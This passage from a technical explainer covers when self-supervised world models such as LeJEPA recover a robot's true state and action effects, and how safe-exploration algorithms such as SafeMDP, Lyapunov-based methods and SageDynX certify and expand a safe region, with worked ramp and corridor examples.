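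Extra structure can remove the ambiguity. In a time series, the true components are independent at every time lag as well as at the same moment, so a false solution has to satisfy many more constraints. An observed auxiliary variable that changes the distribution of the components, such as a label for each segment of a recording, has a similar effect if the changes are varied enough. Restricting the mixing function g can also help. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* proves identifiability for conformal maps, which preserve angles locally, though a camera is not guaranteed to be such a map. Too strong a restriction makes the problem trivial. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that if the matrix of derivatives of g is orthogonal everywhere, then g is just a rotation or reflection plus a shift.

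A robot's log contains two of these kinds of structure, because it is a time series and it records the robot's actions. How much this structure helps depends on how the robot behaved.

### What prediction without actions recovers

One popular way to learn from images is a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, which predicts the encoder's output for the next image instead of the image's pixels. Training this way can fail because an encoder that maps every image to zero makes perfect predictions. LeJEPA, a recent version, prevents this by pushing the distribution of the learned coordinates towards a standard Gaussian.

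*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, by David Klindt, Yann LeCun and Randall Balestriero, proves that under suitable assumptions this recipe recovers the true state up to a rotation or reflection. Each hidden variable has a standard Gaussian distribution and follows

z′ = r·z + √(1 − r²)·η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and r is the correlation between consecutive values. The encoder minimises the expected squared distance between its outputs for consecutive images, subject to the Gaussian constraint. Since the constraint fixes the variance of the outputs, minimising the distance is the same as maximising their correlation.

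The proof uses Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with each other under a Gaussian distribution, to split any candidate coordinate into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-degree parts. The part of degree d has correlation rᵈ across consecutive images. With r = 0.9, a linear coordinate has a correlation of 0.9, a quadratic one 0.81 and a cubic one 0.73, so any nonlinear part lowers the overall correlation. The best encoder is therefore linear in the true state, which rules out the cube and the spiral, and the Gaussian constraint forces the linear map to be a rotation or reflection, Q.

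The guarantee is specific to Gaussian worlds. Klindt and colleagues prove that, among worlds whose hidden variables are independent and stationary with additive noise, only the Gaussian makes every optimal encoder linear when the training constraint fixes just the covariance of its outputs. In linear component analysis, by contrast, the Gaussian is the one distribution for which separation fails, because a rotation leaves it unchanged. Klindt and colleagues accept the unknown rotation. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds*, a later preprint (2026), adds that the shape of the state space matters. It considers an arm with two joints, whose angles wrap around, and finds that a target of incompatible shape can force the encoder to distort the space. The parcel robot has the same problem with its heading, since 359 degrees and 1 degree are neighbours.

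A rotation is harmless for many planning tasks. If the cost depends only on the distance to a goal, the best plan in rotated coordinates is also the best plan in the true ones. But rotation matters for a wall, which lies in a particular direction. Suppose the state consists of position and heading, and the wall is where position equals 1. Each learned coordinate mixes position and heading, so the wall becomes a slanted line. *DSReg* (2026) warns that such mixing can leave predictions untouched while removing the variables that precise control needs. Without measurement noise, an engineer can still locate the line from only two images with known positions, provided the two don't duplicate each other in the learned coordinates. If the distortion were arbitrary instead of a rotation, known positions in one part of the corridor would reveal nothing reliable about the wall.

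The same guarantee assumes that the encoder has as many outputs as the state has variables. Klindt and colleagues found that an encoder with too few outputs keeps some directions of the state intact and loses the rest. They leave open what determines which directions it keeps. For a robot near a ledge, one of the lost directions could be the distance to the edge.

Their experiments support the theory where its assumptions hold. In artificial worlds with up to 2,048 hidden variables, a linear map between the learned and true variables explained over 99.9% of the variance. In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, an encoder trained on rendered images of Gaussian-distributed joint angles reached 95%. With data from 10,000 episodes of a trained policy, the true angles never explained more than half of the variance in the learned coordinates, though the learned coordinates explained about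 80% of the variance in each angle at the best spacing between frames. The policy's data broke several assumptions, since the angles were not Gaussian, the two joints moved at different speeds and the angles could wrap. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the drop came from the narrow range of states.

Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data with something close to a random walk that spreads evenly in all directions. This is easy for a robot whose positions have a standard deviation of 17 centimetres and whose walls are a metre away. But a shelf 10 centimetres from the centre line would cut off a large part of the distribution, and the permitted positions would no longer be even approximately Gaussian.

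### Adding actions

A model trained to predict states without seeing actions recovers how the state evolves on average under the policy that collected the data. In the wide corridor, it recovers the closed-loop coefficient of 0.5, and even a robot with perfect coordinates could not determine from this whether the floor is dished or domed. Zhang and colleagues ask when one training objective recovers both the coordinates and the effect of each action.

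Their world follows zₜ₊₁ = A zₜ + B aₜ + ξₜ, where ξ is Gaussian noise. States and actions are jointly Gaussian, and the state has a standard Gaussian distribution at every step. The observation function g can be any invertible function. The learner chooses an encoder and a predictor to minimise

E‖h(oₜ₊₁) − F(h(oₜ), aₜ)‖²

while the encoder's outputs stay standard Gaussian. Whether this works depends on two numbers.

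The first, the *representation margin*, concerns the coordinates. Let R be the covariance matrix of Az + Ba, the predictable part of the next state. Because the state has unit variance in every direction, each eigenvalue of R is the share of the next state's variance that the current state and action can predict in one direction. The margin is

γ = λ_min(R) − λ_max(R)²

The second term is there because a quadratic feature built from the most predictable direction has a predictable share equal to λ_max². If λ_max² exceeds λ_min, the encoder may predict better by using that feature than by representing the least predictable part of the state.

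Tight control can shrink this margin. Suppose the robot's state consists of its position across the wide corridor and the brightness of the lighting. The lighting drifts slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between steps, so its predictable share is 0.9² = 0.81. Under the rule u = −0.8x, the position has a correlation of 0.5 between steps and a predictable share of 0.25. The margin is then 0.25 − 0.81² ≈ −0.41, and the theorem does not guarantee that the encoder will represent the position at all. A controller that cancelled each deviation in a single step would reduce the position's share to zero, because the next position would be pure noise. Random steering helps because the predictor receives the action as input. On the dished floor, random steering with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the position's share from 0.25 to 0.40, which is still too little to make the margin positive.

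The second number is the *action margin*, ρ, the smallest variance of the actions in any direction given the state. It is zero when the action is a fixed function of the state, as under u = −0.8x. It plays the same role as the remainder u − k·x in the least-squares analysis, except that the robot now has to learn the state from which it computes the remainder.

If both margins are positive, Theorem 1 states that every optimal solution satisfies

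h(g(z)) = Qz and F(y, a) = QAQᵀy + QBa

for some rotation or reflection Q. The learned world is thus a rotated copy of the true one, with the right response to every action.

The proof starts from the fact that the predictor with the smallest squared error is the conditional mean. Minimising the error therefore means maximising the predictable part of the encoder's output. As in the passive case, Zhang and colleagues decompose the encoder into Hermite polynomials. Linear components have a predictable share of at least λ_min, and components of higher degree have at most λ_max². If γ is positive, the encoder that minimises the error must therefore be linear, and the Gaussian constraint again makes this linear map a rotation or reflection. Substituting h(g(z)) = Qz into the dynamics gives the predictor, but only for the states and actions in the data. If ρ is also positive, the Gaussian data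 have positive density at every combination of state and action, so a continuous predictor that is correct almost everywhere on the data is correct everywhere.

### Small errors on familiar actions

No real training run reaches the exact optimum, so a second theorem bounds the error in the coordinates by a constant times the encoder's excess loss divided by the representation margin γ. When γ is small, even a small excess loss can allow a large error. The bound holds only for actions distributed as in the data, but a planner has to compare actions that the policy that collected the data seldom took.

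In Theorem 3, Zhang and colleagues construct, for any δ > 0, a predictor whose mean squared error is δ on the policy's own actions but δ/ρ on counterfactual actions, which have the same average in each state but unit variance around it. They add an error term to the true predictor that is proportional to the action's deviation from that average in the direction where the policy's actions vary least, with coefficient √(δ/ρ). The deviation has variance ρ on the policy's data and 1 on the counterfactual actions, so multiplying by the squared coefficient gives errors of δ and δ/ρ.

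They apply this to a policy a = √(1 − σ²)·Kz + σ·η, which mixes a fixed response to the state with random exploration. The matrix K keeps the total variance of each action at 1. Here ρ = σ², so the error can grow by a factor of 1/σ². With σ = 0.1, exploration accounts for 1% of the variance in the actions and the factor is 100. The factor applies to squared errors, so a typical error of one centimetre on familiar actions can become ten centimetres on counterfactual ones.

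The theorem shows that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that training will find it. However, ordinary sampling noise is enough to produce the same kind of error. In the wide corridor, 400 steps with random steering of 0.1 left a standard error of 0.05 in b, the strength of the steering. This causes an error of 5 millimetres for a command 0.1 away from the usual one and 5 centimetres for a command 1 away, so the squared error is again 100 times larger.

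Zhang and colleagues tested their theory with two-dimensional states and four observation functions: a spiral, a parabolic shear, a sinusoidal shear and a composition of several waves. The observations were points in the plane, so the encoder had to undo a severe distortion but did not have to interpret pixels. They trained each network on 100,000 transitions and ran each setting five times.

In the first experiment, the actions were fully random and the representation margin varied from −0.26 to 0.24. Errors in both the coordinates and the dynamics fell as the margin rose, with no jump at zero. A positive margin is therefore sufficient for recovery, but recovery doesn't suddenly fail when the margin is slightly below zero.

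The second experiment varied σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. At σ = 0 the networks made accurate predictions for the policy's own actions but large errors for others, and they got the separate contributions of state and action wrong. Both problems shrank as σ increased, while the error in the coordinates stayed low, which suggests that the missing action variation caused them. Zhang and colleagues drew their test actions from one wide distribution at every σ, so the experiment confirms the trend but not the exact factor of 1/σ². They also had to adjust the environment noise slightly as σ changed, to keep the distribution of states the same. The theoretical factor of 100 at σ = 0.1 is untested, because the smallest positive σ was 0.2, where the factor is 25.

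They then used the learned models for planning. The planner had a fixed list of 210 action sequences, each repeating one action for six steps. It encoded an observation of the goal, predicted where each sequence would end, and picked the one with the predicted endpoint closest to the goal. For each of the 180 goals, some sequence on the list would have reached it exactly, so any miss was due to model error. At low σ, the chosen sequences often ended far from where the model had predicted. The average miss fell sharply as σ increased and was nearly zero at the highest levels.

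### What a safety limit does to the guarantee

Gaussian exploration is unbounded, so however small σ is, the policy will eventually try every action in every state, including full speed towards the wall. The last step of Theorem 1 depends on this, but any hard safety rule would forbid it.

Suppose a filter keeps the steering within 0.3 of its usual value. Adding c·max(0, |deviation| − 0.3) to the true predictor, where c is any number, gives a continuous function that matches every transition the robot could record. For a deviation of 1 it is wrong by 0.7c, and nothing in the data limits c. The guarantee therefore holds only for the permitted actions. The problem arises because the theorem assumes linear dynamics in the world but lets the predictor be any continuous function, as a neural network would be. Restricting the predictor to linear functions from the start would avoid it, since a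 linear function that is right on a small interval is right everywhere. The safety limit also makes the actions non-Gaussian, so strictly speaking the part of the proof that recovers the coordinates no longer applies.

In practice, an agent without a filter has much the same problem. With σ = 0.1, a deviation of more than 0.5 is a five-standard-deviation event, with a probability of about one in 1.7 million. A log of 100,000 steps has about a 6% chance of containing at least one. The theorem's extension to all actions relies on data that a careful agent would take a very long time to collect.

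With a filter, checking only the action margin can also miss the gap, because ρ is calculated from an average over states. In the Gaussian setting, the variance of the actions is the same in every state, so averaging loses no information. But suppose 5% of the steps are near the shelf, and the filter overrides all random steering there. The average variance falls only from 0.0100 to 0.0095, even though the variance near the shelf is zero. If the floor there behaves differently, the model can be badly wrong in the place where the filter was needed.

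*AnyGoal* (2026) reports a pattern like this in world models trained on expert demonstrations. Its experiments held the state fixed, changed the model's action input and measured how much the model's response changed. The models were less sensitive to the action where the goal tightly constrained the expert's behaviour, for example while the expert carried a peg towards its hole. This is an association across states, so other differences between the states could contribute to it.

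Zhang and colleagues acknowledge further limits to their theory, which so far rests on this one preprint. It covers linear Gaussian dynamics and has no finite-sample result, so it doesn't establish how many transitions the robot would need. It also recovers only the average next state, while a safety rule usually depends on the noise as well. If the robot's predicted position is 10 centimetres from the wall, its chance of hitting the wall is about 2% when the noise has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres and about 16% when the standard deviation is 10 centimetres. Once the average is right, the robot can estimate the noise from its prediction errors, but that is a separate step that also needs enough data.

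Assuming that g is invertible means assuming that a single image contains the whole state. This fails when the state includes speed, which a still image doesn't show, or when a shelf hides the robot from the camera. Some properties don't show up even in a sequence of images unless the agent acts in a way that reveals them. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) tested whether simulated objects' shape and stiffness could be read from a world model trained on them. Shape could be read at least 99.75% of the time, but stiffness could not. Classifiers given the original images identified stiffness 33.0 to 33.5% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common answer. Even with the exact mechanical state, results were unstable, ranging from 28.5% to 39.5%. The failure therefore arose because soft and stiff objects looked too much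 alike over a short recording with those particular forces, not because the encoder had discarded the information. A robot that is allowed to touch parcels only gently could face the same problem.

### Models restricted to what actually happens

If the log can't determine how the environment responds to every action, the agent can instead learn a model that covers only the actions it takes. The theoretical preprint *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) defines such models for finite sets of actions and observations.

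The ordinary environment model treats two histories as the same state if they give the same predictions for future observations under *every* possible sequence of future actions. In the restricted version, the predictions only need to match for actions that the agent's policy takes with positive probability. For any other action, the model returns a special symbol, ⊥, and enters a sink state that it never leaves. The joint model takes no actions as input and predicts the whole stream of actions and observations that the agent and environment produce together.

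The restricted model can be finite even when the unrestricted one is infinite. In their example, a hidden bit is 0 or 1. One action resets it by a fair coin toss and the other leaves it alone, and after each action the agent gets a noisy reading. If readings are wrong 20% of the time, one reading after a reset gives odds of 4 to 1, two matching readings give 16 to 1, and each further matching reading multiplies the odds by four. A model that has to cover any number of consecutive "leave alone" actions therefore needs infinitely many states, because there is no limit to the number of different beliefs the agent can reach. If the agent's controller always resets the bit after leaving it alone once or twice, only a few of these beliefs occur, and the restricted model needs six states, including the sink.

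Baltieri and colleagues prove that the joint model determines the restricted one. If the joint model is in a state where the policy takes action a with probability q(a) and the pair (a, o) has probability p(a, o), the restricted model predicts observation o after a with probability p(a, o)/q(a), or returns ⊥ if q(a) is zero. Each ordinary state of the restricted model corresponds to one or more states of the joint model, so the restricted model has at most one more state than the joint model. No such general relation holds for the unrestricted environment model.

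In the five-cell corridor, models A (the floor continues) and B (it drops) produce the same filtered log, so they share one joint model and one restricted model, which returns ⊥ for "right" from cell 4. The robot can learn this restricted model correctly from permitted data. A standard neural network has no ⊥ output, so it wouldn't mark the move as unsupported.

A planner that treats ⊥ as forbidden can use the restricted model to combine familiar moves in new ways, for instance to find a shorter route among cells 1 to 4. It cannot plan the move to cell 5. The policy that collected the data determines which moves are familiar, so a model learned from data collected under a stricter filter gives the planner fewer choices.

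The definition distinguishes zero probability from positive probability, but a designer can't always tell them apart from a finite log. An action that the policy takes once in a million steps is formally supported, but the robot may never have seen its result. The designer would have to replace the rule with a minimum number of observations, which the earlier bound of √(S/n) can help set.

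## Extending the safe region as the model improves

A robot that only repeats familiar moves stays in cells 1 to 4 for good. To go further, it has to certify a move it has never made, using data from the moves it has. One family of methods does this in rounds. Safe data improve the model, the better model certifies a few more actions, and those actions supply data for the next round. The methods model different things and guarantee a return in different ways, but they follow roughly the same loop:

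1. Start from some states and actions that the designer already knows to be safe.
2. Fit a model to the data, with error bounds that determine which models are still plausible.
3. Certify the actions that are safe, and leave a way back, under every plausible model.
4. Carry out a certified action whose outcome is still uncertain, and record what happens.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when no certified action has an uncertain enough outcome.

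The starting set can be as small as a single state, but without it the robot has no safe way to collect its first data.

### A ramp in one dimension

Suppose the parcel robot has to climb a ramp that gets steadily steeper. Its safety margin x metres up the ramp is g(x) = 2 − 0.5x, and it tips over wherever the margin is negative, so the true limit is x = 4. The robot isn't given this formula, only that x = 0 is safe and that the margin changes by at most L = 1 per metre. Enough readings at one spot also give it a guaranteed lower bound on the margin there, which we take to be 0.2 below the true value.

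At x = 0 the true margin is 2, so the robot can be sure of a margin of at least 1.8. The margin can't fall by more than 1 per metre, so every point up to x = 1.8 is safe. The robot drives there and measures again.

| Position of measurement | True margin | Guaranteed margin | New certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 1.80 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 2.70 |
| 2.70 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 3.15 |
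| 3.15 | 0.425 | 0.225 | 3.375 |

Each round halves the remaining distance to x = 3.6, where the true margin is 0.2 and the guaranteed margin is zero. The robot therefore never certifies the last 40 centimetres before the true limit at x = 4. Better measurements that reduced the error bound to 0.1 would move the final limit to 3.8. But halving the error takes about four times as many readings at each spot, and no finite number of readings gets the robot to 4.

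Suppose also that the ramp levels off higher up, so that the margin is positive again beyond x = 5. The robot never certifies any of that region. The guarantee from a measurement weakens steadily with distance, so a measurement that certified a point beyond 5 would also certify every point on the way, including the unsafe stretch between 4 and 5, which is impossible if L is valid.

If the robot assumes L = 2, it climbs more slowly, with limits of 0.90, 1.58 and 2.08 in the first three rounds, but it still converges to 3.6. If it assumes L = 0.4, which is less than the true slope of 0.5, the first measurement certifies everything up to 4.5, and the robot may tip over. Overestimating L only slows the robot if it can stop anywhere on the ramp. If it can stop only every half metre, overestimating L can also keep it from reaching positions that are safe, because it can advance only when a round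 certifies at least another half metre. With L = 1 the robot gets to 3.0, with L = 2 it gets to 2.0, and with L = 4 it never leaves the foot of the ramp.

### Keeping a way back

The ramp example takes for granted that the robot can reverse. To enforce their return requirement, Moldovan and Abbeel compute a lower bound on the chance of getting home. Their algorithm plans with the averaged dynamics P̄ but subtracts a penalty at each step for disagreement among the possible models:

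penalty(s, a) = Σ_s′ E[ max(0, P̄(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)) ]

The expectation is over the agent's belief about the true P.

For the door that either always opens or never does, with even odds, the penalty is ¼ for each of the two outcomes, or ½ per push. The lower bound v then satisfies v = −½ + ½ + ½v, so v = 0. The true chance is ½, so the bound is too cautious but still safe. If the agent is 90% confident that the door opens, the penalty falls to 0.18 per push and the bound rises to 0.8, against a true chance of 0.9.

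The algorithm first finds the return policy with the best bound from each state. It then looks for the outbound policy that collects the largest bonus for visiting little-known transitions, among those whose average bound meets the required level. After every step it updates the belief and plans again. The prior belief replaces the constant L, because it determines how much an observation in one place reveals about its neighbours.

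Turchetta and colleagues can check for a way back with much less computation, because their agent is given a map of where every move leads and only has to search it. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, models the unknown safety margin as a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two states are correlated. Given the measurements so far, the process provides a mean and a standard deviation for the margin at every state, which together give a confidence interval. SafeMDP intersects each new interval with all the earlier ones, so the certified set never shrinks.

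SafeMDP chooses where to measure from the certified states that might extend the safe set. A state qualifies if a margin at the top of its current interval would certify at least one new state. Suppose the robot has certified the ramp up to x = 2.7, and the interval for the margin at x = 1 is 1.3 to 1.5. Even a margin of 1.5 would certify the ramp only up to x = 2.5, so more readings at x = 1 would not extend the safe set. Among the states that qualify, the agent picks the one with the widest interval and takes the shortest certified path there.

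Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeMDP never visits an unsafe state and eventually certifies every state that can be certified from the starting set using measurements of accuracy ε. Every state it certifies could also be certified using perfect measurements. On the ramp, the final limit is therefore between 3.6 and 4.

When the dynamics themselves are unknown, the agent can't look up a return path on a map. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues instead use a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of distance from a resting point that the controller reduces at every step. If the function decreases from every state where its value is below some level, the system stays in that set of states and moves back towards the resting point. The proof that the set is safe therefore also shows that the system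 will return, so the agent doesn't have to plan a way back.

In the wide corridor, let the function be x², where x is the robot's position in metres relative to the centre line. Suppose the robot's model predicts that the next position is 0.5x, with an error of at most 0.8x². In the worst case, the next distance from the centre line is 0.5|x| + 0.8x², which is smaller than |x| when 0 < |x| < 0.625. The robot can therefore try different steering commands within 62.5 centimetres of the centre line, provided that no plausible model predicts they would take it outside that region. If the new data reduce the error bound to 0.5x², the certified region grows to one metre on each side.

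Berkenkamp and colleagues also adjust the controller to make the certified region as large as possible, and prove that this region always lies inside the true safe region. They prove that exploration makes progress, but only under further assumptions about the model and about which states the agent can reach. The certified region must be a level set of the chosen function, even if the truly safe states form a different shape.

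### Learning the dynamics in a single run

Unknown dynamics also complicate step 4 of the loop, because the robot can't steer precisely to the place where it should measure. Earlier methods mostly assumed that it could, or that someone would reset the system between runs. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) makes neither assumption.

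Their agent looks for a plan that keeps within the limits and ends in the safe set under every plausible model. Under at least one plausible model, the plan must also pass through a point where the uncertainty is at least ε_d. The agent then carries out the plan. If the true path stays close to the predicted one, the agent passes near the uncertain point and learns from it. If the path deviates, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the agent has just collected data there. Either way, it obtains at least one measurement where the uncertainty was ε_c or more, provided that

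ε_d = ε_c + L_w · (1 + q + q² + … + q^(H−1)) · (ε_c + η̄), with q = L + L_w

Here H is the length of the plan and η̄ is the largest possible disturbance. L limits how fast the controlled dynamics can change from one state to the next, and L_w does the same for the model's uncertainty.

Because of the sum, ε_d can become large for long plans. With ε_c = 0.01, L_w = 0.1, ten steps and no disturbance, ε_d is about 0.026 if L = 1. If L = 1.5, small deviations grow along the path and ε_d is about 0.19. With L = 1.5 and twenty steps, ε_d is about 20, so the agent would ignore almost any uncertainty. Disturbances add a term that more data cannot remove, so the achievable accuracy has a floor proportional to η̄.

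The guarantee needs several other assumptions. The designer must know a bound on the disturbances and a bound B on the *kernel norm* of the dynamics, which is larger for functions that vary more, as measured by the kernel. A known controller must be able to keep the system inside some starting region, whichever plausible model is correct. Within that region, the agent must be able to get from any state to any other in a limited time.

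Prajapat and colleagues then prove that, with high probability, the agent never violates a constraint and finishes exploring after a finite number of steps. By then, the uncertainty is below ε_d at every state and action that a certified policy could reach under any plausible model. Up to a short detour at the start, the certified policies also include every policy that is truly safe by a margin ε and connected to the initial policies through other such policies. The theorem excludes safe policies without this connection for the same reason that the level ground beyond x = 5 is excluded.

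An agent with a task doesn't need to learn all of this. The second algorithm, SageDynX, compares the highest reward that any plausible model allows with the reward guaranteed for the best certified policy. It stops exploring once the two are close enough. To stop early in this way, the agent must already know the dynamics inside the starting region to within ε_c.

They also prove that any algorithm with such a guarantee needs at least on the order of (1/ε²)(log 1/ε)^(n/2) samples for a common kernel, where n is the number of state variables. SageDynX needs at most on the order of (1/ε²)(log 1/ε)^(2n). They describe the two bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors, but those factors can be large. With six state variables, ε = 0.01 and all constants set to 1, the upper bound is about 900,000 times the lower bound.

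In simulation, SageDynX flew a drone with six state variables along a heart-shaped path and drove a racing car with four state variables. Regret was measured as the distance from the path of an agent that knew the dynamics, and SageDynX's was about a tenth of that of two baselines. One baseline never learned, and the other explored first and pursued the task afterwards, like ActSafe, a method for neural-network agents. This second baseline had to explore for a fixed 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car, which accounts for part of its higher regret. The theoretical result rests on this one preprint, and its reward guarantee covers only a finite planning horizon.

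### Random disturbances and repeated runs

A known limit on the disturbances is a strong assumption for a robot in gusty wind. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) allows unbounded random disturbances and a small probability that the agent will be unsafe. The agent chooses among controls described by a few numbers θ, such as the two directions in which it will accelerate during a run.

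The agent runs one control Q times and estimates the probability distribution of the state at a chosen moment. From this it estimates the probability that the state is in the safe region and the probability that a reset is possible from that state. Smoothness lets it extend the estimates to similar controls and nearby moments. It certifies a control only if the lower confidence bounds on both probabilities are high enough, then tries the certified control with the greatest uncertainty.

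Brogat-Motte and colleagues assume that the agent starts with at least one safe control and one that permits a reset, that the state distributions are smooth, and that bounds on the kernel norms of the safety and reset probabilities are known. Under these assumptions, they prove that every control the agent tries meets the safety and reset requirements, and that the errors in all three models are proportional to a chosen tolerance η within the final certified set.

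The safety requirement is weaker than a chance constraint on the whole run, because it limits the probability of being unsafe at each moment separately. Suppose the limit is 10% and a different tenth of the runs is unsafe at each of ten moments. The control satisfies the requirement even though every run is unsafe at some point.

The theorem's guarantee may also require a lot of data. For sufficiently smooth systems, the agent tries on the order of η⁻³ controls, and running each of N controls N³ times is enough. The total number of runs can therefore grow as η⁻¹², so halving the tolerance η could require 4,096 times as many runs. This is an upper bound, and smoother systems need fewer runs.

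Brogat-Motte and colleagues simulated a vehicle moving in a square area with strong disturbances in one part. The vehicle had to end each run near its starting point. After 1,000 rounds, they tested the predicted safety probabilities on 1,000 controls. The mean squared error was 0.0023 with no safety or reset requirement during learning, 0.37 when the permitted probability of failure was 50%, and 0.70 when it was 10%.

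An error of 0.70 is worse than always answering "one half", which can't give a mean squared error above 0.25. This is probably because the regression returns values close to zero where it has no data, so it predicts that many safe but untried controls are unsafe. These errors don't make the agent less safe, but they prevent it from using those controls. They don't contradict the theorem, which covers only the certified set. Brogat-Motte and colleagues don't analyse the size of that set, so the theorem doesn't show how much of the safe control space an agent will eventually be able to use.

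### Where the expansion stops

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies how large the safe region can be when the dynamics are deterministic. The paper's model lists, for each state and action, all the next states that are still possible. A *feasible zone* is a set of state-action pairs in which every state meets the constraint and every possible next state also has an action in the zone. An agent that keeps to such a zone can therefore stay safe forever.

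Yang and colleagues' algorithm alternates between computing the largest feasible zone under the current model and using data from the whole zone to improve the model. Inside the zone, only the true next state remains on each list of possible next states. Outside it, the algorithm deletes next states that would require the dynamics to change faster than an assumed constant L allows. The zone never shrinks and the lists never grow, so with finitely many states and actions the process must stop. The zone is then the largest one the model permits, and the model is the most precise one that data from the zone permit. They call this the equilibrium of safe exploration and argue that it is the proper goal of the field.

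They also prove that continued expansion requires some form of inference beyond the data. If a zone is already the largest one for a model, no more pairs can be added, because at least one added pair would have a possible next state outside the enlarged zone. The zone can grow only after that next state is ruled out. The agent can't collect data on that pair because it is outside the zone, so ruling out the next state requires an assumption that connects the dynamics inside the zone to those outside. One such assumption is a limit on how fast the dynamics change. A much stronger one is that the dynamics are linear with the same coefficients everywhere.

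Deleting every impossible next state is NP-hard, so the practical algorithm uses a quicker test that misses some. The agent stays safe, but the safe region may stop expanding early.

The first experiment used a *double integrator*, a simple system in which the action changes the velocity and the velocity changes the position. Positions and velocities were whole numbers. The agent started with exact knowledge of the dynamics near the resting point and knew every other next state to within a distance of 2. With the true constant, L = 1.73, it took eight rounds to certify the entire zone that an agent with perfect knowledge could certify. It did so without identifying the dynamics everywhere. Outside that zone, it still couldn't predict much, and each list of possible next states contained an average of 5.6 wrong ones.

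An assumed L of 1.90 also led to full recovery, in ten rounds. With L = 2.00, the agent recovered only 1.08% of the zone. The change is probably so abrupt because distances between states on the grid can only be 1, 1.41, 2, 2.24 and so on. If two state-action pairs are one unit apart, constants of 1.73 and 1.90 both rule out next states that are 2 apart, but a constant of 2.00 allows them. The robot that could stop only every half metre on the ramp got stuck for a similar reason.

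The result also depended on how much the agent knew at the start. When it knew the exact dynamics for states within a distance of 1 of the resting point, instead of 2, it recovered just 0.44% of the zone.

Exploration recovered 95.78% of the feasible zone for a simulated unicycle avoiding an obstacle, but only 52% for a pendulum. Yang and colleagues can't tell whether the pendulum's true equilibrium is that small or whether their approximate test stopped the expansion too soon. Raising the pendulum's L from 3 to 4 reduced recovery to 8.55%.

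### Constants that safe data cannot confirm

All of these guarantees depend on prior knowledge about how the environment varies. On the ramp, this knowledge is the constant L, which safe measurements can't confirm, just as in the five-cell corridor. Suppose the margin follows the same line up to x = 2 but then falls by 2 per metre, reaching zero at 2.5. The measurements at 0 and 1.8 are the same as before, so the robot again certifies everything up to 2.7 and tips over at 2.5 on its way there.

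Methods based on Gaussian processes usually require the designer to supply an upper bound B on the unknown function's kernel norm, and the width of the confidence intervals depends on B. Data alone can't provide this bound. Suppose the kernel has height 1, and the function is a bump of height 1 in the explored region plus a dip of depth 3 far away. Its norm is √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2, but the smoothest function that fits the measurements around the bump omits the dip and has a norm of 1. In general, the smallest norm among functions that fit noise-free data is only a lower bound on the true norm, and safety requires an upper bound.

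Fiedler and colleagues made this objection to SafeOpt in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024). SafeOpt looks for the best setting of a controller without trying unsafe ones, and Turchetta and colleagues extended it to create SafeMDP. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no practically relevant case in which anyone had used the most promising formula for the norm to derive a numerical bound from realistic engineering knowledge. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) adds that invalid bounds led to significant safety violations in numerical experiments. It concludes that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice if their safety depends on a bound on the norm.

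Fiedler and colleagues proposed LoSBO, which bases safety only on a noise bound and a limit on the slope, much as the ramp example does. An engineer can at least interpret these numbers, such as a maximum slope in degrees of tilt per metre, but not a kernel norm.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) replies that estimating a maximum slope is about as hard as estimating a norm. It estimates the norm from data, deliberately too high, and proves the resulting algorithm safe. *PACSBO* (2024) had already dropped the requirement for a known norm bound. Such a safety guarantee can't rest on safe data alone, because a dip in the function far from those data wouldn't affect them. It also needs an assumption about how the explored part of the function relates to the rest.

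A generous overestimate of the norm may leave the agent with almost nothing to explore, since exploration nearly stopped in Yang and colleagues' first experiment when L was only 16% too high. Brogat-Motte and colleagues suggest such an overestimate when the norm is unknown, and warn only that exploration may be slower.

Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high L and lowering it until the agent finds a reasonable solution, without going below the true value. But a larger certified region doesn't mean that L is still high enough. On the ramp, lowering L from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the first certified limit from 3.6 to 4.5, and the robot tips over in part of the added stretch. Yang and colleagues also describe a statistical method that estimates L from the steepest slopes in existing data. The method helps if the data include the steepest places, but on the ramp that bends at x = 2, data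 from below the bend would give an estimate of 0.5.

The kernel is an assumption too. In the preprint *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) start from a known linear model and use a Gaussian process to learn what that model leaves out. In one test, the missing part was a simple quadratic. With a popular family of kernels, the 95% intervals contained the truth only about 34% of the time. If the errors were Gaussian, the intervals would have had to be about 4.5 times as wide to reach 95% coverage. With another standard kernel, Matérn-5/2, coverage was 74.5%.

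Tonini and colleagues correct for this by widening the intervals until they contain at least 95% of a separate set of measurements. This doesn't require knowing the true function, and it would have exposed the 34% kernel. But if those measurements also come from the certified region, they test the intervals only there, while the next expansion depends on the intervals just outside it.

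## Choosing informative actions under safety constraints

Methods that extend a safe region usually try the certified action with the most uncertain outcome. But two equally safe experiments of the same length can differ greatly in how much they reveal. *Experiment design*, a branch of statistics, studies how to choose inputs that produce data for the most accurate estimates possible. Under a safety rule, the aim is to find the most informative inputs among those the rule allows.

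### Measuring what an experiment will reveal

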